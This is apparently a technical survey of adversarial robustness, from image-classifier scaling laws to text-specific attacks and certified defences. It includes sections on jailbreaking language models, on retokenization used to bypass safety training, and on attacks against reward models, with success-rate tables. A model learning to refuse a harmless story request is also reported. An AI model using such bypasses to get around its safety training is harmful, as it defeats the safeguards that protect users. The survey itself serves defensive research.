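More computing power has improved robustness, but at a diminishing rate. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. It also finds that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

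*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolates such trends to estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The extrapolation goes far beyond the observed data and assumes that the methods stay the same.

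The same work found that people classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because about one in ten no longer fits its original label. For those images, a change of 8/255 also crosses the boundary that people draw between classes. A classifier that kept the original label would count as robust on the benchmark but be wrong by human judgement, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at this perturbation size.

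### Attacks outside the budget

The penalty counts only inputs that a permitted change can push across the boundary, so it gives no protection against other kinds of change. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255. The best, a Swin-L network, had 79.7% ordinary accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images.

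The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car", rather than altering photographs slightly. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight categories and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. Each classifier predicted the answer in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases when tested on the pictures made to produce disagreement between it and another classifier.

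The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, however good they were. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must choose one, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. The more informative finding is that the search could produce hundreds of pictures that people label consistently but robust classifiers disagree on.

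A fairer test used 17 other robust models from the leaderboard, which were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training at 4/255 therefore gave these models boundaries that partly match human ones, but large differences remained in images outside the strips on which the models were trained.

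## Limits set by model size, data and dimension

Training with a penalty or against an attacker can only select among the functions a network can represent. If none of these functions is both accurate and stable, no penalty can succeed. Several theorems describe such cases, mostly for networks that are too small for the data they have to fit.

### The law of robustness

Fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ adjustable parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them with a gentle slope can take far more. Their result concerns noisy labels, where even the average label at each input leaves some squared error, called the noise level. If a function with $p$ parameters and $d$ input values has a training error clearly below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants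 and logarithms, at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

To keep the slope bounded, $p$ must therefore be about $nd$.

The factor $d$ comes from an assumption about the inputs called isoperimetry. A distribution satisfies it with constant $c$ if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2e^{-dt^2/2cL^2} .$$

A function with a gentle slope is almost constant over nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs scaled to a length of about 1 satisfy this with $c=1$. For such inputs in 3,072 dimensions, a function with a slope of at most 1 ($L=1$) differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million.

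The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of 1 and −1, leaving out constants:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Because it is almost constant, it cannot take both values often. One of them has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. To fit $n$ random labels, the function must take this rare value at about half of the inputs. The probability of that is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
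3. With $N$ functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most $Ne^{-nd/L^2}$. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.
4. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size behaves like a list of functions with $\log N$ of about $p$. So $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law of robustness can fail for three-layer networks without a limit on parameter size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves a version for two-layer networks that does not need this limit.

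About $nd$ parameters are also enough for a function with bounded slope to fit any labels. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump on each training input, with a height equal to its label. Random inputs in many dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps do not overlap, and storing their positions and heights takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. However, the resulting function does not generalise, because it returns zero for almost every new input.

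The law applies only to functions that fit some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion, and they cite experiments that support this.

### From slopes to margins

von Berg and colleagues prove a version for classifiers that replaces the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average margin over the data distribution. They assume that even the best available classifier makes some errors. If a classifier fits the training labels better than that by a fixed amount, and $p$ is at least $n$, its class stability is at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. With $p = n$ and inputs of length about 1 in 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.018. An average margin that does not shrink with the dimension again requires about $nd$ parameters.

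Their proof applies isoperimetry to the signed distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is almost constant too. If the average margin is 0.2 in 3,072 dimensions, with $c=1$, the classifier gives the same label to all but about one input in two million. So no classifier of any size can divide a single isoperimetric cloud into two large categories with wide margins.

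The theorem is more relevant when each category forms its own clouds, and von Berg and colleagues note that it extends to such mixtures. A stable classifier then gives each cloud one label, except in small regions around individual training examples. In that case, it needs the extra parameters to memorise wrongly labelled examples without narrowing the margins elsewhere. A much smaller network might separate the categories well if it ignored those examples.

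### How many parameters CIFAR-10 would need

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. This figure depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs.

If photographs lie on a suitably curved surface within the space of all pixel arrays, the law can hold with $d$ replaced by the dimension of that surface, called the intrinsic dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. An intrinsic dimension of 40 would reduce the requirement for CIFAR-10 to 2 million parameters. But scale also matters, since a sphere of radius 0.1 behaves as if it had 100 times as many dimensions, which would raise the effective dimension from 40 to 4,000. The 2 million figure also covers only changes along the surface, while an attacker can make changes that move an image off it.

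Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces isoperimetry with exponential concentration, under which large deviations are more likely. The original bound still holds as long as the number of parameters is not much larger than $n$. For larger networks, Peter proves a weaker bound, which requires only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters for a bounded slope. Peter also shows that for some distributions this weakening is unavoidable once the network is large enough. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that if inputs are only assumed to be bounded, without any concentration, the factor $d$ disappears from the law.

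| Assumption about the inputs | Parameters required | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry in all pixel dimensions | $nd$ | 154 million |
| Exponential concentration | $n\sqrt d$ | 2.8 million |
| Isoperimetry on a 40-dimensional surface | $40n$ | 2 million |
| Bounded inputs | $n$ | 50,000 |

These figures leave out substantial constants and logarithms. With the constants in Peter's version of the original law and $c=1$, the bound for CIFAR-10 rules out a Lipschitz constant below 1 only for networks with fewer than 600 parameters, even at the most favourable noise level. The product $nd$ therefore describes how the requirement grows, but engineers could not use it as a threshold for checking a network.

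Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law gives 1 to 10 million parameters for an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained network had in 2021. That estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. If the effective dimension is 40, a figure they also cite, the same 14 million images would need only 560 million parameters, which robust networks had already reached.

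Von Berg and colleagues found a benefit from width, but they did not test the threshold either. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide, until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training labels. To estimate the margin of each image, they strengthened an attack until the label changed. On CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did, while the usual weight norms did not track test accuracy as closely. The pattern was similar for convolutional networks and, on MNIST, for networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

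The widest fully connected network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, yet stability had already levelled off. von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the best boundary this type of network can achieve. Test accuracy was only around 50%, so that boundary is poor, and more width would probably not have fixed it.

Size is not sufficient for robustness in theory either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which the first layer is random and only the last is trained. In the setting they study, these models remain fragile however large they are.

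### A task that defeats every network of a given size

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) construct tasks on which every accurate ReLU network of a given size is unstable, although a larger network is both accurate and stable. Only the first two input values matter. In one version, the possible inputs are numbered $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the first value is $1/(k+\tfrac12)$, which gives 0.667, 0.4, 0.286 and so on. The true label depends only on this value and is 0 for odd $k$ and 1 for even $k$. The second value also identifies the label, because it is 0 for odd $k$ and a tiny number $\delta$ for even $k$.

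1. A small network can divide the second value by $\delta$ and classify every input correctly, including new ones.
2. An attacker can set the second value to zero, a change of at most $\delta$. The network then has only the first value to go on, so its inputs lie along a line.
3. Along a line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units consists of at most 101 straight pieces. It can cross the threshold between the labels at most 101 times, so it must get at least one of 103 alternating inputs wrong.
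4. A network with enough pieces can follow all the alternations and ignore the second value.

The third step depends only on the number of pieces, so it holds for any training method. Changing the loss, adding a penalty or training against attacks cannot make a network of that size classify all the inputs correctly and still do so under attack. For these tasks, premise 4 of the ill-posedness explanation fails unless the designer enlarges the network.

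The assumptions are much less natural than the conclusion. The label depends on which of a series of bands the input's first value falls into. The bands get narrower as their index $k$ grows, and the hundredth is 0.0001 wide. Bastounis and colleagues give large $k$ enough probability that bigger samples keep reaching narrower bands. The theorem guarantees a separation of $(Cm)^{-4}$ between differently labelled inputs, where $m$ is the size of the training or validation set, whichever is larger, divided by the permitted probability of failure. Doubling the sample size therefore makes the guaranteed separation 16 times smaller.

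The proof requires $C$ to be about 4 million. For a network with 100 hidden units and a success probability of 90%, the theorem requires about 4 billion examples, and it guarantees that an attack succeeds on at least one of them. If half of the examples are used for training, the guaranteed separation is about $10^{-68}$, and the larger network is guaranteed to be stable only against changes smaller than this. A sharper proof could improve the constants, but the bands would still shrink as the sample grew.

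Staying with a small network also loses little accuracy. About 11% of inputs lie beyond the hundredth band. A network with 100 hidden units could classify the first hundred bands correctly from the first value and give all other inputs the same label. It would be right about 95% of the time, and changing the second value would never affect its output. The theorem only rules out a stable network of that size with perfect accuracy.

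The most important difference between natural images and this task is that collecting more photographs does not bring a photograph of a cat closer to being one of a lorry. Pixel values also change in steps of about 0.004. The theorem can't account for the failure of undefended image classifiers, because it guarantees successful attacks on fewer than one example in ten million, whereas attacks on these classifiers succeed on nearly every photograph. The mechanism is more plausible than the numbers, since a network may well learn a fragile shortcut when the robust rule is too complicated for it. Bastounis and colleagues link their proof to the fragile, predictive features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

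### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which even an unlimited network would not help. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. The first input value equals $y$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ values is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.03, so each of these values is almost useless on its own, but the sign of their average matches $y$ 99.9% of the time.

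An attacker who can change each value by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move every weak value's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the weak values have the same distribution as they would for the other label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least $1-a$ has robust accuracy of at most $19a$ against this attack. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% for a classifier with 99% accuracy, and at most 76% for one with 96% accuracy.

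The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the first value and the average of the others disagree. Without an attack, this happens mostly when the first value is wrong, in about 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the first value in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the two disagree mostly when the first value is right, in about 95% of cases. The classifier still follows the first value at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most about 19%.

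Morris and colleagues describe this as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier and would hold even with unlimited data. The result is compatible with their own bound on how far adversarial training moves the boundary. That bound assumes continuous densities, whereas the first value here is always 1 or −1. The bound is also informative only for small budgets, and the budget here is large enough to reverse the evidence from every weak value.

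Adversarial training still works well in this example. A standard linear support vector machine can reach over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, whereas training against the attack gives 95% for both. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on MNIST. With more examples it lowered accuracy, as one would expect if a standard network needs plenty of data to learn the weak features.

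Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, replies that the conflict may come from the classifiers rather than the task. In the first of two constructions, each input value is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 values, their sum is typically about 2,000 for one label and −2,000 for the other, so a linear classifier makes almost no mistakes. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to this attack, and among those that add up some of the values, the more accurate ones are more fragile. But a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

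Nakkiran's second construction is more general because it doesn't rely on rounding, which works only for binary inputs. The label is a function $g(z)$ that takes exponentially long to compute from $z$, and one extra input value encodes the label so faintly that a small change can erase it. The classifier can easily read the label from that value until an attacker erases it, and then it has to compute $g$. Bastounis and colleagues use the same approach but fix the network size instead of limiting computing time.

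Nakkiran assumes that robust image classifiers exist because people seem to be robust. The evidence partly supports this. People still classify attacked CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the best robust models do, so much of the models' present shortfall cannot be inherent in the task. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. A classifier as robust as people might have to give up that extra accuracy.

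### Larger networks and finer grids

In an inverse problem, by contrast, refining the grid on which a computer represents the unknown usually makes the problem worse conditioned, as in numerical differentiation. A coarse grid is therefore a crude form of regularisation.

Unlike these unknowns, a network's weights have no true values that anyone needs to recover. Adding weights lets the network represent more functions, some of which may fit the same labels with wider margins. In the alternating task, for example, extra hidden units let the network do without the fragile second value. Keeping a network small can therefore have the opposite effect to using a coarse grid, particularly if the network has to fit noisy labels.

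A larger network can also fit the data with more functions, and training may not choose a stable one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data with simple and complex features. When the allowed input changes were small, adversarially trained networks relied on the simple features alone. When larger changes were allowed, a robust classifier would have needed both kinds of feature, and training reached only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly image classifiers favour simple functions. Robustness to the four gradient-based attacks tended to improve as the classifiers became more complex, but a stronger preference for simple functions could help against Pixle, which uses only the model's output scores.

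## Text and other discrete inputs

Language models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible change to a text therefore adds, removes or replaces one token, whereas a photograph can change by an amount too small to see. Much of the theory of ill-posed problems concerns errors that shrink towards zero, and that part is of little use for text.

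### Every text classifier is continuous

The usual distance between two texts is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Two different texts are at least 1 apart, so a sequence of texts that converges to a given text must eventually equal it. The labels then converge too, whatever the classifier. Hadamard's stability condition therefore holds even for a classifier whose label for each text was chosen by a coin toss. The definition of a convergent regularisation also becomes trivial, because data with an error of less than one edit are exact.

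The Lipschitz constant of the label is no more informative. A sequence of single edits can turn any text into any other, so a classifier that uses both labels must change its answer at some single edit. If the labels are 0 and 1, the ratio of label change to input change is 1 at that edit and never larger anywhere else. Every such text classifier therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, just as every such image classifier on a connected set of inputs has an infinite one.

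The margin is still useful for text, where it is the smallest number of edits that changes the label. Class stability is the average margin. Von Berg and colleagues consider class stability well suited to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because it doesn't require a Lipschitz score function. Their definition uses Euclidean distance, though, so text would require an edit distance instead.

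But a wide margin is sometimes wrong. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" differ by one word and have opposite labels. A classifier must either mislabel one of them or change its answer after a single edit, so its robust accuracy against one-word edits on such pairs can't exceed 50%, however large the network is. Liu and Hansen's result about stable image classifiers doesn't cover these sentences, because it applies to inputs far from the true boundary.

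### Three ways to rank the same edits

A different distance measure might assign small distances to harmless edits and large ones to harmful edits. The obvious candidate is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before processing them. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings.

Suppose a small model treats each word as one token and gives it a two-number embedding, with "good" at (2, 0.3), "bad" at (2, −0.3) and "superb" at (1.2, 0.9). Misspelt words all share an "unknown" token at (0, 0.3). The size of a replacement is the distance between the two words' embeddings, and the size of an insertion is the length of the new word's embedding, which is 0.5 for "not", "I" and "think". These numbers are invented, but "good" and "bad" are also close together in many real embeddings, because they occur in the same kinds of sentence.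 The table compares five edits of "the film was good".

| Edited sentence | Characters changed | Words changed | Embedding distance | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was goood | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | Positive |
| the film was bad | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | Negative |
| the film was not good | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | Negative |
| the film was superb | 6 | 1 | 1.0 | Positive |
| I think the film was good | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | Positive |

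The typo is the smallest edit in characters but the largest in embedding distance. By either measure, any size limit that allows "superb" also allows both edits that reverse the meaning.

This matters for Tikhonov's penalty, which needs a distance to define how steep a score is. A natural version for text adds up the squared differences in score between neighbouring texts. Take just the two sentences with and without "not", with labels of −1 and 1, and minimise

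$$(f_1-1)^2 + (f_2+1)^2 + \lambda(f_1-f_2)^2 .$$

The solution is $f_1 = 1/(1+2\lambda)$ and $f_2 = -f_1$. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores shrink from ±1 to ±1/3, although a good classifier should keep them apart. We could apply the penalty only to pairs with the same meaning, but we would first have to know which pairs those are, which is much of what the classifier is supposed to learn. The norm that makes differentiation stable has the same drawback, because using it requires already knowing the slope.

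In practice, researchers use stand-ins for meaning. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies classifiers against synonym substitution, treating a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms. In the invented example, the nearest neighbour of "good" is "bad", so such a certificate would guarantee the wrong behaviour. Embeddings that keep opposites apart would avoid this particular mistake. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, prefer edit distance but call it a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

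### Why the theory still works for pixels

Digital images are discrete too. A CIFAR-10 image is one of finitely many arrays ($256^{3072}$), so strictly speaking every classifier of such images is also continuous. The continuous theory is still useful because pixel values have a meaningful order and the steps between them are tiny. A brightness of 100 lies between 99 and 101 and looks almost the same as both, whereas the numbering of tokens is arbitrary. The fast gradient sign attack with a perturbation size of 8/255 changes each pixel value by exactly eight steps, except near black or white, where it clips values to the valid range, so the result is another valid image.

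The approximation becomes rougher at very small budgets. An image file stores values only in whole steps of 1/255, so with the $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 common for Lipschitz-constrained networks, an attacker can change at most 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, by one step each.

### The same text as different tokens

Even identical text can reach a model as different inputs. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts text in one standard way. But if the vocabulary contains all the pieces, there are eight ways to cut the four letters of "good", and the number doubles with each extra letter. Wolf and Kudriashov (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, report that models cope with many non-standard versions, although these never occur in training. But cutting the same text differently can also change a model's behaviour,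 and attackers have used this to get around safety training.

A stability penalty has a sound basis when the input change is a different tokenisation, because the same text should get the same answer. Wolf and Kudriashov train models to agree across different tokenisations of a prompt, and prove that this leaves the optimum of training unchanged. Across three model families, this training made models more robust to adversarial tokenisation but reduced their accuracy somewhat on benchmarks, so a penalty can reduce accuracy in practice even if it leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on randomly chosen tokenisations.

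### Treating embeddings as continuous

Researchers usually apply the continuous theory to text by perturbing the embeddings instead of the words, as *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) explains. The loss has gradients with respect to the embeddings, so a trainer can use the same attacks as for images.

However, most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) replaced each perturbed embedding with the closest token and recovered the original tokens, even though the perturbations had changed the model's input substantially. The limits on perturbation size are also small compared with the distances between tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) allowed each embedding to move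 by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 141% of that length apart. Robustness within such limits therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to replacing even one word, although the attacker can move all the embeddings at once.

A Lipschitz bound could in principle extend the guarantee to larger changes, but transformers make this difficult. Their main component, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, with larger weights on more similar tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long.

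Three tokens are enough to show why. Let their vectors be the single numbers $x$, $c$ and $-c$, and let the first token's weight on a token with value $v$ be proportional to $e^{xv}$. Its output is then

$$\frac{x e^{x^2} + c\,e^{cx} - c\,e^{-cx}}{e^{x^2} + e^{cx} + e^{-cx}} ,$$

which has a slope of $(1+2c^2)/3$ at $x = 0$. The slope is 1 for $c = 1$, 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$. A small change in $x$ shifts the weights between two distant values, so the average moves a long way.

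A real vocabulary contains finitely many embeddings, so their size is bounded, and *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) derives Lipschitz bounds for that case. Attention's local Lipschitz constant can still grow with the length of the text, but *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that it grows at most like $\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens of bounded size. In measurements on BERT and GPT-2, it grew like about $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text and $\sqrt n$ on inputs built as worst cases. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the constant by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 in the worst case.

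These figures are for one attention layer, and a bound for a whole model multiplies many of them. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained a transformer with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, the model predicted the right token 21% of the time. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$. The true constant is probably far smaller, but a bound that large can't certify anything.

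### Does robustness transfer to real words?

Training in embedding space could still help in practice. Most of the tests use attacks that reword or extend a request until a language model complies with something it should refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against embedding perturbations and then attacked them with real text. Robustness improved considerably on average, and the training took about 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trains on token-level attacks. But two of the models remained highly vulnerable to one type of attack.

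They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a token-level attack, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this was calculated from only four data points.

*MixAT* (2025) tested embedding-trained models against a wider range of attacks. The table shows the attacks' success rates against Zephyr-7B, an open language model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if at least one attack in the set worked.

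| Training | Token-level attack | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations (two versions) | 5% and 12.5% | 70% and 67.5% |
| Paraphrased requests | 55% | 77.5% |
| Embedding perturbations around paraphrases | 12.5% | 15% |

Embedding training transferred well to the token-level attack but left most requests open to some other attack. The combination did much better, probably because a paraphrase can lie farther from the original in embedding space than a small perturbation can reach. The rates come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that only 40 requests were tested, so small differences mean little.

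Success is easier to define for models that score texts. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The attacker had up to 512 steps to edit an answer that people had rejected so that it scored higher than the answer they had preferred. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting failures as 512.

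| Training | Gradient-guided token swaps | Typos and moved words | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% (94) | 93.3% (98) | 99.3% (49) |
| Embedding perturbations | 92.7% (123) | 89.0% (148) | 98.0% (66) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 68.3% (258) | 73.7% (226) | 97.0% (76) |

Embedding training slowed the attacks but rarely stopped them, and training on real token swaps helped more against all three. Tamber and colleagues used a large attack budget because smaller ones can make models look more robust than they are. This may partly explain why their results look less favourable than those of Xhonneux and colleagues, though the models and tasks also differ.

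*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical account of why training against embedding changes provides any robustness to input changes. It studies a simplified transformer that multiplies each input by an embedding matrix. An input change of length $r$ then moves the embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max} r$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest singular value, so training against embedding changes of that size also covers the input change. The paper's bound on the error under attack improves as training allows larger embedding changes, and is better when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Penalising the variance of the singular values gave six real language models a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

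The theorem uses singular values, as the theory of inverse problems does, but its proof assumes that the inputs are vectors of real numbers that can change by any amount. It therefore connects two continuous spaces and does not cover the step from embeddings to words.

A model that is robust to one phrasing may not be robust to another with the same meaning. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained on token-level attacks refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training set were phrased as commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

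### Certificates for a few edits

The safe-radius argument for images also works for text because it doesn't depend on the type of distance, as *Lipschitz Thinking* notes. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) apply it to character edits in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. If one edit changes the gap between the top score and any rival by at most $G$, a text with a gap of $g$ is safe for $g/G$ edits, rounded down. With $G = 1$, a gap of 2.5 certifies two edits and a gap of 0.9 certifies none. To compute $G$, they multiply bounds for each layer, using the same distance between sequences of vectors as in the film example.

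On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, their classifier was 74.8% accurate. The method certified 38.8% of items against one character edit and 13.9% against two. For one edit, they could also check every variant, up to 85,686 per item, and found that 62.1% of items were safe. The certificate misses more than a third of these but takes about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

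Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared two ways of keeping $G$ small. One adds $\lambda G$ to the training loss, and the other builds the limit $G \le 1$ into the network. The comparison directly tests premise 4 of the ill-posedness explanation, that a regulariser which restores stability removes the sensitivity. The results below are for SST-2, a set of film reviews on which a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 55.7% of the time.

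| Training | Accuracy | Certified for one edit | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.1% | 0.0% | 450 |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 84.5% | 0.0% | 44 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 79.7% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0.1 |
| Built-in limit | 65.6% | 10.7% | 1.0 |

The penalty reduced $G$ from 450 to 6.9, but the number of certified texts barely rose, presumably because the score gaps shrank as well. The strongest penalty appears successful only because the classifier gives nearly every review the same label. The built-in limit gives a more useful result but greatly reduces accuracy.

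The method covers only simple convolutional networks that take individual characters as input. With a tokeniser, changing one character can alter several tokens, and nobody has a Lipschitz bound for tokenisation.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem and so also works for transformers. Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so *RS-Del* (2023) deletes parts of the input at random instead, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method to texts with more than two categories. Each copy of the text loses each word with probability $p$, and the copies vote on the answer as usual. For $r$ replaced words, the guarantee follows in three steps:

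1. Make the same random deletions in the original and the edited text.
2. With probability $p^r$, the deletions include all $r$ replaced words. The remaining texts are then identical and get the same answer.
3. The probability of any answer therefore changes by at most $1-p^r$.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same bound for any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and replacements. With $p = 0.9$, two edits can lower the winning answer's probability by at most 0.19, six by 0.47 and seven by 0.52. Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies robustness to at most six edits. The classifier also receives only about a tenth of the words, and a four-word sentence disappears from 66% of the copies.

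Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by deleting a larger share of the words in long texts than in short ones. They tested several methods on classifying Yelp reviews, which average 134 words, into five ratings. They counted wrongly classified reviews as having a radius of zero.

| Method | Accuracy | Average certified radius, in words |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.3% | – |
| Hiding 90% of words (certifies replacements only) | 57.2% | 0.61 |
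| Deleting 90% of words | 58.6% | 0.75 |
| Deletion rate that depends on length | 57.0% | 0.99 |

Among correctly classified reviews, the best average is about 1.7 words. Huang and colleagues also report that their method increases the median number of texts a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 134-word review has nearly seven million possible single-word replacements, so each extra edit adds almost seven orders of magnitude.

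A certificate that covers every one-word replacement or insertion guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same when "good" becomes "bad" or "not" is inserted. This is usually reasonable in a 134-word review, where one word seldom decides the rating, but in a four-word sentence such an edit can reverse the meaning, so the certificate guarantees a mistake. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a similar effect of length for character edits. The AG-News items they could certify averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others.
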